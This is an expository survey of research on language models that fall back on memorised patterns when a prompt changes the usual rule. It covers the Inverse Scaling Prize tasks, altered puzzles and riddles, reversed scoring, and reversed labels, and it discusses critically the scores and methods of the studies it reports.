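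Instructions seemed to help more here than in the leg test. The researchers told three models to describe any misleading features first and then answer without relying on them. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 16% to 42%, but that is about the level of guessing, so the instruction may only have made it less confident in the wrong answer. Llama 3.2 11B rose from 35% to 50% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 38% to 52%, which is better evidence of improvement. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by no more than two percentage points.

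Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained the Llama and Qwen models on some of the patterns and tested them on others. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on the original quiz questions with misleading features and on ordinary questions.

| Training examples | Llama, misleading | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, misleading | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
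| Original misleading pictures | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Synthetic misleading pictures | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Synthetic misleading and ordinary pictures | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Training on synthetic examples raised accuracy on unfamiliar misleading patterns by 38 points for Llama and 43 for Qwen, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 17 and 14 points. Adding ordinary pictures to the training set recovered about half of that loss but reduced the gain on misleading patterns. The test used only about 25 patterns. The synthetic set was also ten times as large as the original one, which may explain part of its advantage.

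Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had relied on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions, and then learned a general skill of paying attention to the whole scene. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut, which is to avoid the most obvious answer, since that answer was wrong in every misleading example. This would help with unfamiliar misleading pictures but hurt on ordinary ones, where the obvious answer is usually right. BERT similarly began to reject valid inferences along with invalid ones after retraining on HANS.

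### Newer models

Scores on the altered pictures have risen considerably since 2025. The next table gives scores published by the Chinese company ByteDance in ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) and on the web page for its next series of models, *Seed2.0*. They are percentages for the whole test, including the illusions.

| Model | Score | Published with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 21.7 | Seed1.8 |
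| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3 | Seed1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.2 | Seed1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 | Seed1.8 |
| Seed1.8 | 62.0 | Seed1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.8 | Seed2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.1 | Seed2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5 | Seed2.0 |
| Seed2.0 Lite, April version | 80.6 | Seed2.0 |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24.3% here but 16.0% in Vo and colleagues' tests, and ByteDance took some of the figures in the Seed1.8 table from technical reports instead of running the tests itself. ByteDance also has an interest in how its own models compare with others. But an eight-point discrepancy can't explain a rise from about 20% to 80%, so the effect has almost certainly shrunk for the best models. It remains large for GPT-5.4, which got more than half of the questions wrong.

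Size alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. In Vo and colleagues' tests, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL was slightly less accurate than the 7-billion version and gave the usual answer more often (68% of the time versus 53%). With longer reasoning, accuracy on some of the questions rose to a peak of around 40% and then fell. Newer models may also have trained on the test pictures or similar ones, since the researchers made their data public.

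The overall scores may also average over large differences between subjects. Vo and colleagues tested GPT-5 separately, and it averaged 31%, well above the five earlier models. It got 85% of the chess questions right but only 5% of the leg questions. ByteDance did not publish separate scores for legs, so the newer models could have improved much less on five-legged dogs than on chessboards. It also did not publish the share of errors that matched the usual count.

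## Memorised phrases and redefined words

A model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog may have failed to see the fifth. Tests in plain text avoid that problem, because the model receives every word it needs. The best-known ones come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest in which McKenzie and colleagues chose eleven winning tasks, including Memo Trap, from 99 submissions. *Inverse scaling* is the tendency of larger models to do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. In three of the winning tasks, an instruction conflicts with a familiar phrase, spelling or meaning.

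| Task | Sample prompt | Right answer | Habitual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow | heavy. | fonder. |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat the input: "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." | prios | priors |
| Redefine | Redefine π as 462. What is the first digit of π? | 4 | 3 |

The Resisting Correction prompt also includes two sentences with correct repetitions, then the start of the third repetition, up to the word "follow". People find all three tasks easy. Paid workers agreed with the intended answer to every question in a sample of at least 50 from each task.

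### Comparing two probabilities

The models did not have to write anything. McKenzie and colleagues took the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible answers and rescaled them to add up to 1:

P(heavy) = p(heavy.) / (p(heavy.) + p(fonder.))

If an answer has several tokens, p is the probability of the whole sequence. A model gets the question right if P is above 0.5 for the correct answer, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

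Researchers can use this method to test models that haven't been trained to answer questions. But it ignores everything else a model might write. Suppose a model gives "stronger" a probability of 90%, "heavy." 0.2% and "fonder." 0.1%. The model passes, with a P of 0.67, although it would almost never write "heavy".

McKenzie and colleagues point out another problem with Memo Trap. A model might begin with "fonder" and still go on to follow the instruction, for example by writing "fonder and the suitcase heavy". They suggest adding a full stop to both answers to rule this out. The example in their paper already has full stops, so it is unclear how many of the 936 questions have this problem.

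### Accuracy and model size

The contest used several series of models from different developers, each covering a range of sizes. In most series, accuracy on Memo Trap fell steadily as the models got larger. GPT-4, which McKenzie and colleagues added later, scored below 50% and below every GPT-3 model.

The results for Redefine were noisier. In every series, the smallest model did better than guessing and the largest did worse than the smallest. In more than half of the series, the largest model scored 50% or lower. On Resisting Correction, larger models generally did worse. Four series showed signs of recovery at larger sizes, but DeepMind's Chinchilla was the only one whose largest model beat its smallest.

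The small models may not have been following the instructions. All three sample prompts contain the right answer ("heavy", "prios", the 4 in "462") but not the habitual one. Language models tend to repeat recent words from their prompts, so a small model could score above 50% without understanding the request. A control prompt that mentioned "heavy" without asking for it would show how much of the score came from repetition.

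### Why a larger model can do worse

Larger models memorise more of their training text. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study by Nicholas Carlini and others in which a model ten times larger memorised roughly 19% more of its training data. Models also memorise repeated text, such as famous sayings, much more readily. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains more generally that a larger, more confident model will choose a wrong answer more consistently if that answer is more probable in ordinary text than the right one.

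This can't be the whole explanation, because larger models are usually better at following instructions too. The result depends on which of the two grows faster, as these invented numbers for three models illustrate.

| Model | Prior odds for "fonder" | Instruction multiplies the odds of "heavy" by | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 to 1 | 3 | heavy, by 3 to 2 |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 | 50 | fonder, by 20 to 1 |
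| Large | 2,000 to 1 | 10,000 | heavy, by 5 to 1 |

The instruction affects the medium model much more than the small one, but the medium model still does worse because it has memorised the saying so well.

McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic's models at 15 points in training, up to 400 billion tokens. On Memo Trap and Redefine, the larger models improved at first and then got worse, while the smaller ones generally kept improving. Each model's parameter count stayed the same, so the decline must have come from further training. This fits the idea that a growing prior overtook the instruction, although nobody measured the two separately.

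The same thing can happen with computer code. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes a test in which a line of Python swaps the names of two built-in functions, so that "len" prints and "print" measures length. After the swap, the correct way to print the length of x is len(print(x)), but large models preferred the usual print(len(x)).

### Accuracy sometimes recovers in still larger models

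Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, repeated the contest's tests on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the original contest. On six of the eleven tasks, accuracy fell with size and then rose again, which they call *U-shaped scaling*. Unlike the U in children's past tenses, which describes one learner over time, this one compares models of different sizes. Accuracy kept falling on four tasks and rose throughout on one.

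Memo Trap and Resisting Correction were among the six tasks with an upturn, but Redefine was not. The table shows percentage accuracy with the original prompt, with one solved example, and with an example that also included written reasoning.

| Task | Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Original | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memo Trap | One example | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
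| Memo Trap | Example with reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Resisting Correction | Original | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Resisting Correction | One example | 95.2 | 90.9 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
| Resisting Correction | Example with reasoning | 0.8 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 98.1 |
| Redefine | Original | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine | One example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Redefine | Example with reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

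Despite the upturn, the largest model still did worse than guessing with the original Memo Trap prompt. McKenzie and colleagues replied that the larger PaLM models still performed worse than the small ones on both tasks.

But the evidence for the initial fall is also weak. The 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for the other three, so it differed in more than size. Without it, only Redefine still showed a clear decline in accuracy. Accuracy rose at every step on Resisting Correction and hardly changed before rising on Memo Trap.

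Wei and colleagues suggest that each prize task contains an easier "distractor task", such as reciting the familiar saying. In their explanation, which they call speculative and did not test, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore the distractor and do what the prompt asks. McKenzie and colleagues were less sure that size would help when the problem was a strong prior. Larger models might learn when to rely on the prompt, but more training on ordinary text might also strengthen the prior.

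Some Redefine questions are better explained by a distractor than by a memorised fact. In one example from Wei and colleagues, the model is told to treat a number as text and asked for the first digit of 998+109. The right answer is 9, but a model that can add may answer 1 because the sum is 1,107. A model that can't add has little reason to choose 1.

Adding one solved example made accuracy on Redefine roughly the same at every model size. On the other three tasks where larger models had kept doing worse, accuracy now fell and then rose as model size increased. The largest model's accuracy on Redefine rose from 44% to 69%, so it must have been able to give the unusual answer to many of the questions it had got wrong. The example may have clarified the instruction or taught the model that the less obvious option tends to be right.

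Written reasoning helped a lot on Memo Trap but little on Redefine, where the largest model gained about six percentage points over the same example without reasoning. For the tests with reasoning, the researchers scored the models' written answers instead of comparing two probabilities. A model could therefore score far below 50%, as the smallest one did on Memo Trap and Resisting Correction.

### Reasoning models

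In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models on nine of the prize tasks, varying how much reasoning they requested and recording how accuracy changed.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Fell when reasoning began, then stayed level | Rose | Rose |
| Resisting Correction | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Redefine | Rose | Roughly level | Roughly level |

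Longer reasoning therefore helped or made little difference, except for Claude Sonnet 4 on Memo Trap. The researchers could not switch reasoning off in the two OpenAI models, so for those they compared only shorter with longer reasoning. More importantly, they did not compare smaller and larger versions of the same model, so the retest doesn't show whether larger models still do worse on these tasks.

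Longer reasoning did cause errors on some new tasks that Gema and colleagues designed. One prompt mentioned an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematical statements, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. Gema and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning and larger model size expose different weaknesses.

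Inverse scaling with size also occurs outside tasks designed to produce it. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports it on 7.7% of the benchmark problems it examined. The paper attributes it to how the prompts led models to respond rather than to a basic limit on what larger models can do.

### Harder questions about redefined constants

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea behind Redefine to 15 constants and to units of measurement, and tested 19 models. Its prompts gave a constant a new value or replaced it with another constant. The questions ranged from naming a constant's first digit to multi-step calculations. An answer counted as *anchored* if the model was right before the redefinition and wrong after it. The table gives the percentage of anchored answers for three sizes of Meta's Llama 3 when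 the models wrote their own answers.

| Redefinition | Question | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unrealistic new value, such as π = −10 | Mainly the first digit | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| A very different constant | Mainly the first digit | 20 | 33 | 27 |
| A very different constant | Several steps | 20 | 33 | 53 |

The top row is close to the original Redefine task, and the largest Llama gave no anchored answers there. The bottom row looks like inverse scaling, but the increase from 20% to 53% is a change from only three questions to eight. When the models chose from several options instead, the figures in that row were 20%, 73% and 93%.

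Stringli and colleagues' definition of anchoring also favours weaker models. An answer counts as anchored only if the model could answer the original question, and larger models can usually answer more of the hard ones. For the hardest questions, especially those that swapped constants, they found that models with higher original accuracy gave more anchored answers. It would be fairer to divide the number of anchored answers by the number of questions each model originally got right.

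Some anchored answers may not be mistakes. One prompt redefines π as Planck's constant, a very small number from physics, before a question about the Earth's surface area. The expected answer uses the new value of π. But redefining a symbol doesn't change the Earth's size, so a model that gives the usual area may have interpreted the redefinition correctly.

### A later sentence can reverse a redefinition

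Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, studied what happens when a sentence that follows a redefinition uses one of the words involved. They tested one 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They combined 30 words, including "dog", "sleep" and "cold", into 870 ordered pairs. They explain the design with the words "mouse" and "letter".

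Each prompt told the model to interpret one word as if it were another. An ordinary or odd sentence could follow, such as "The mouse eats crumbs" or "The letter eats crumbs". The prompt ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". The researchers used ten sentences for each word and recorded the probability the model gave each of the two words as the next token.

The redefinition by itself clearly overcame the words' ordinary meanings. When the prompt said to interpret "letter" as "mouse", the average probability of the redefined word ("letter" in the cat sentence) rose from 0% to 59%, while that of the usual word ("mouse") fell from 18% to 2%. But the prior was much weaker than in a famous saying, since the model had given the usual word a probability of only 18% without the redefinition.

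Adding a sentence without a redefinition made little difference. After a redefinition, the effect depended on how the sentence related to it.

| Instruction | Added sentence | Relation | Effect on the preferred word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs. | Reinforcing | Hardly any change |
| Interpret "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs. | Competing | Changes from "letter" to "mouse" |
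| Interpret "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs. | Contradicting | Changes from "mouse" to "letter" |
| Interpret "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs. | Compatible | "Mouse" becomes less likely but remains preferred |

Goworek and Dubossarsky repeated the experiment on 56 of the pairs with four other wordings of the instruction. When the redefinition applied to the rest of the conversation, a contradicting sentence lowered the probability of "mouse" by about 40 percentage points and raised that of "letter" by about 50. A competing sentence had the opposite effect, moving each probability by about 30 points. The effect of a compatible sentence was less consistent across the four wordings, ranging from a 15-point fall in the probability of "mouse" to a 7-point rise.

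Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model combines the instruction with evidence from later usage. They also acknowledge that it may simply be repeating recent words from its input. In both reversals, the word that became more likely was the one in the added sentence. But repetition can't easily explain everything, because the same sentences had little effect without the redefinition.

### Failure or reasonable interpretation?

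People also reinterpret instructions in light of what comes next. Goworek and Dubossarsky give the example of someone who says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left. The listener may reasonably conclude that the speaker no longer wants tea, although the speaker never withdrew the request. Similarly, someone who says to interpret "mouse" as "letter" and then writes "The letter eats crumbs" may have mixed up the two words, so switching to the other interpretation could be sensible.

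In the competing case, the model may not have disobeyed. The instruction to interpret "letter" as "mouse" concerns how to understand "letter", and doesn't forbid the model from writing "mouse" to refer to a mouse. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that they gave an instruction about interpretation but measured which word the model would produce. In one alternative wording, they told the model to change only how it understood the words, and later sentences still affected its choices.

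Another wording applied the redefinition to "the next sentence only". The added sentence was that next sentence, so the ordinary meanings applied again in the final one, and the model would be correct to complete it with the usual word.

The results are therefore better evidence that context affects how a model applies an instruction than that it fails to follow one. They come from a single model that could not reason before answering, and they include no human comparison. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, human agreement on the right answers made the models' errors easier to identify. Giving people the same redefinitions and added sentences would help show which of the model's changes of interpretation are unreasonable. A single sentence was enough here, whereas other researchers have overridden instructions with repeated contrary examples in a conversation.

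## Familiar puzzles with changed rules

A puzzle that goes back to Fibonacci starts with one pair of newborn rabbits. Each pair produces a new pair every month from its third month of life, and no rabbit ever dies. Each month's total is the sum of the previous two (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), which gives 144 pairs in the twelfth month. If the puzzle is changed so that the first pair is permanently infertile, the answer is one pair, and a model that answers 144 has solved the original puzzle instead.

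*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that made this mistake on a version of the puzzle. It dismissed the literal meaning of "permanently infertile" as trivial, interpreted the phrase as "temporarily infertile", and returned to the Fibonacci numbers. A non-reasoning model correctly concluded that the population would stay the same. The changed condition is a fact about the rabbits rather than a command, but the model still has to choose between what the prompt states and a familiar answer.

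### How Jang and colleagues altered the problems

The test has 84 maths problems and 80 puzzles based on ten well-known ones. Most of the changes to the puzzles make the answer obvious.

| Familiar puzzle | Change | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the one heavy coin among 12, using a balance | All the coins are identical | None is heavier |
| Make room in a full garage with infinitely many spaces | The garage is only partly full | Use an empty space |
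| Measure 3 gallons with jugs of other sizes | One of the jugs holds 3 gallons | Fill that jug |
| Find a scroll in a sorted row with the fewest inspections | Its position is known | One inspection |

For the maths problems, GPT-4o-mini wrote five altered versions of each of 220 competition questions. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, checked that each version was consistent, solvable and different from the original. A person with mathematical training then reviewed them, and 84 of the 1,100 versions remained.

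A wrong answer could mean that the model misread the question, so Jang and colleagues tried to exclude those cases. GPT-4o-mini read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judged whether any part of it resembled the correct solution. If it did, the response counted as showing understanding (u = 1, otherwise 0). The score is the share of those responses that ended with the right answer:

score = Σ_k u_k c_k / Σ_k u_k

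Here c_k is 1 if response k has the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. If 90 of 100 responses show understanding and 45 of those are right, the score is 50%. A model that writes that the rabbits never breed and then answers 144 has evidently read the question correctly. But the score leaves out responses in which the model went straight to the familiar solution without considering the new condition, and a strong habit could cause that too.

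Jang and colleagues found three recurring patterns in the reasoning. Some models tried one interpretation after another instead of accepting the plain one. Others treated the question as containing a mistake. When a prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, for example, one model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In the third pattern, models ignored some of the conditions.

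The researchers also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy fell sharply only once more than about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, this share grew as the reasoning went on, so the models seem to have started on the altered problem and then drifted towards the familiar solution.

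### Reasoning models often did worse

The table shows the score defined above, in per cent, for models without and with reasoning. The maths problems come from AIME, an American school competition, and MATH500, a standard test set. The table leaves out OpenAI's reasoning models because the company does not give researchers access to their full reasoning.

| Models | AIME, altered | MATH500, altered | Puzzles |
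|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 59 → 49 | 56 → 48 | 41 → 39 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 45 → 33 | 51 → 35 | 74 → 38 |
| Qwen3-235B, off → on | 46 → 24 | 55 → 27 | 74 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 55 → 49 | 61 → 49 | 66 → 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off → on | 59 → 50 | 57 → 56 | 70 → 69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off → on | 58 → 57 | 42 → 40 | 80 → 66 |

The puzzles are the best evidence of an override. With reasoning on, at least 96% of the two Qwen3 models' responses contained something like the right solution, but only 38% of those responses ended with it. Turning reasoning on hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's results, so it doesn't always have this effect.

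The scoring method affects some of the comparisons. On plain accuracy, QwQ-32B did better on the puzzles than Qwen2.5-32B (38% versus 30%). The order reverses in the table because the score excludes the 27% of Qwen2.5-32B's responses that showed no sign of the right solution.

The maths results are less reliable because some of the reference answers are wrong. One sample problem asks for all real numbers x, other than 1, for which (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The reference answer is 3 and −1, but the denominator is zero when x is −1, so only 3 is correct. Another sample gives 1/36 as the smallest value of an expression that can equal 1/84, and a third asks for the least value of a sum that has no least value. Three of the six maths samples in the paper are therefore faulty. A model that reasoned correctly would lose marks on problems like these, which may account for part of the gap.

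Cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 33% to 54% but lowered its score on the original problems from 75% to 31%. Hints that addressed the three patterns, such as a statement that the problem contained no typing errors, raised the score on the altered problems to between 38% and 45%. For o4-mini, however, more reasoning raised the score on the altered MATH500 problems from 39% to 53%.

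### Riddles with the trick removed

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday. The traditional explanation is that his horse is named Friday. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, nothing needs explaining, because Monday is three days after Friday.

For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues wrote 30 pairs of questions, each made up of a real riddle and an altered version without the trick. Nine language models answered every question ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they had answered as if it contained a trick 90.8% of the time.

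The models' advantage on real riddles comes at least partly from memory. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of each riddle and asked for the rest. For every standard-deviation increase in how closely a model could reproduce a riddle, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. This is only a correlation, but it links the strength of a memory to the size of the override, a relationship most experiments in this field do not measure. The human scores on real riddles do not reflect memory in the same way, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle.

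The next table gives each model's results in per cent, ordered from best to worst on altered riddles. A riddle counts as recalled if the model reproduced the rest of it almost word for word.

| Model | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
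| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are among the newest models in these puzzle studies, and their results differ widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than people on the altered riddles, while Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than every older model. The two recalled the same number of riddles, so memorisation can't explain the difference.

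The paper says none of the models used extended reasoning, but the researchers explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons by default, that could account for its lead. The prompt also asked for a definite answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left the models little room to revise an initial answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could score very differently with reasoning on.

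Nobody told the models to take the questions literally, either. A model may treat a question about a cowboy and his days of the week as a misremembered riddle and give the usual answer. That would be reasonable in some conversations, although most people took the same questions literally.

### Football with the scoring reversed

In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) stated the unusual rule outright. They described a penalty shoot-out in which two sides took five shots each, and asked the model who had won. In the ordinary version, each shot that hits the net scores a point. In other versions, a miss scores a point, the lowest score wins, players earn ice cream instead of points, or they shoot a net at a ball. In every version, the model only has to count to five for each side.

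The researchers tested 14 models on 100 games under each set of rules. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Models | Ordinary rules | Misses score | Misses score, ball and net swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cheaper models without reasoning | 98.8 | 95.6 | 96.4 |
| Seven more expensive models without reasoning | 93.7 | 84.6 | 83.1 |
| Two reasoning models | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The ordinary game controls for whether a model can count the shots and name the winner. The more expensive models lost about nine percentage points when misses scored, but they may not have fallen back on the ordinary rules. A side that scores h hits has 5 − h misses, so reversing the scoring reverses the winner unless the game is a draw. With hits and misses equally likely, the chance of a draw is

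C(10,5) / 2¹⁰ = 252/1,024 ≈ 25%

A model that always used the ordinary rules would therefore score about 25% on the reversed game. The weakest model, Gemma 2 27B, scored 48%, compared with 81% under the ordinary rules. It may have used the wrong rule in some games, or made more mistakes of other kinds. Albright and colleagues acknowledge that the models could have been wrong by chance. They could help distinguish these explanations by counting how many wrong answers named the side that would have won an ordinary game.

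Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered average accuracy across all the models from 90.7% to 77.8% when misses scored, and from 96.4% to 84.6% under the ordinary rules. The examples evidently hurt performance in general, for reasons that had little to do with learned patterns about football.

The reasoning models' perfect scores on the football games contrast with the results of Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles. Versions of DeepSeek R1 took both tests and got every game right, but solved only 52% of the puzzles on which the model had shown understanding. This is possibly because the football prompts define a complete game that still takes some working out, while the altered puzzles have such easy answers that a model may respond as if the question contained a mistake.

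### The Instruction-Following Failure Rate

A more direct test is to ask for the opposite of the usual answer, as Farajidizaji and Raina did with small Qwen3.5 models. They call their measure the *Instruction-Following Failure Rate* (IFFR). If C is the set of questions it gets right under the normal instruction, and R is the set for which it gives that same right answer after a contrary instruction, then

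IFFR = |C ∩ R| / |C|

The vertical bars mean the number of questions in a set. On 1,436 school reading questions, the model with 4 billion parameters got about 1,301 right under the normal instruction. When told to choose a wrong option, it still chose the right one for about 1,051 of those, so

IFFR ≈ 1,051 / 1,301 ≈ 81%

The model answered about 25 other questions correctly only when told to get them wrong. These don't count towards the IFFR, because it had not shown that it could answer them.

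An ordinary test would record only the first result, an accuracy of 91%, and the model would look very capable. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, is a more extreme case. It gave the correct sentiment of financial news 93.4% of the time when asked for it, and still gave that sentiment 94.6% of the time when asked for the opposite. Nobody could tell from the normal score that the instruction to give the opposite had almost no effect.

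Counting original answers only under the contrary instruction can also mislead, because a model that can't do the task will seem obedient. On one set of arithmetic problems, the 2-billion-parameter model was told to double each answer and gave the original answer only 3.7% of the time, but it could solve only 5.9% of the problems in the first place. Its IFFR was 21.5%, based on about 11 problems per wording of the instruction.

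The IFFR usually fell as the models got larger. The one clear exception was on the same arithmetic problems, where it was 5.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model and 17.7% for the 27-billion one, although the larger model solved more of them normally (97% versus 78%). The researchers switched reasoning off throughout, and for multiple-choice questions they measured only the probabilities of the four letters as the first token. One version of the instruction told the model to work out the correct option and then choose another, but the model could not write down the first step.

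### Does it help to supply the algorithm?

A model can also fail to follow instructions when no learned pattern conflicts with them. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Accuracy fell to almost zero once there were enough disks. When the researchers put the algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The same thing happened with a puzzle about swapping rows of checkers.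 The researchers found this surprising because following a method should take much less work than finding one.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. Some models' answers stopped partway through, with a note that this was to keep them short. When Lawsen asked several models for a program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, although there were too few trials for a firm conclusion. Lawsen also pointed out that another puzzle in the study, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution for six or more pairs with the boat provided. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) agrees that some of the original problems were impossible.

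Limits on answer length are a weaker explanation. Lawsen estimated that 64,000 tokens would be enough for 12 or 13 disks, but most models failed before nine. A later Tower of Hanoi study, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), allowed 30,000 tokens and no answers were cut off, so the researchers concluded that the token limit was not the main obstacle. By then, Lawsen had revised the argument to say that models stop early whether or not they are close to a limit.

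The programs that Lawsen collected suggest that supplying the algorithm didn't help because the models could already produce it. But writing a well-known program is much easier than carrying out a thousand steps without a mistake. A model that made each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 moves for ten disks in only about 36% of attempts (0.999^1,023).

Neither side's results show that models prefer a learned solution to the supplied algorithm, because both solve the same puzzle and so don't conflict. Failure on the river puzzle may even result from too little practice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on the version with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may have seen few examples of it in training.

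A small Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a changed rule would be a better test of habit. If the player may put larger disks on smaller ones as long as the final stack is in order, the shortest solution for three disks takes five moves instead of seven. If a model was asked for the shortest solution and gave the usual seven moves, the length of the task could not explain the error.

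## Examples with reversed labels

A prompt can contradict a learned pattern without stating any rule. Suppose a model receives the following reviews and labels and has to supply the last label.

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| Amazing film! | negative |
| Waste of time. | positive |
| The cast was superb. | negative |
| I nearly fell asleep. | positive |
| I loved every minute. | ? |

All four examples fit the rule "give the opposite label", so the consistent answer is "negative". But the model has learned from ordinary text that "I loved every minute" is positive. The prompt contains no instruction to give the opposite label, so a model that answers "positive" isn't violating one. That answer may even be right, if whoever wrote the prompt mixed up the labels.

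### Random labels

Early evidence suggested that models hardly use the pairing of texts and labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, usually with 16 labelled examples in each prompt. It scored each model in two ways, for a total of 12 set-ups, and used up to 26 sets of questions. When random labels replaced the correct ones, scores fell by no more than about five percentage points in nearly every set-up. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

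Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences reduced scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Replacing the labels with random English words reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples apparently helped by showing what kind of text to expect and which labels to choose from, while the model had already learned which label went with which text.

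Some of the set-ups scored barely above chance on many classification tasks even with correct labels, so random labels could not have lowered their scores much.

### Why reversed labels are a different test

Reversed labels can show whether a model learns a new rule from its examples, because a model that learns the reversal will give different answers from one that doesn't. Random labels can't show this because they follow no rule. A model does best by ignoring how the inputs and labels are paired and relying on its earlier training, so a good score doesn't show whether it could have learned a new pairing.

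Researchers often score the answers against the *ordinary* labels, so a low score means that the model followed the examples. Suppose a model is normally right in a share a of cases, and reverses a share r of its judgements, whether they were right or wrong. With two labels, its score is

accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

A model that is normally right 80% of the time will score 80% if it ignores the reversed labels and 20% if it always follows them. If it reverses half of its judgements, it will score 50%. A score at the level of guessing therefore doesn't mean the examples had no effect.

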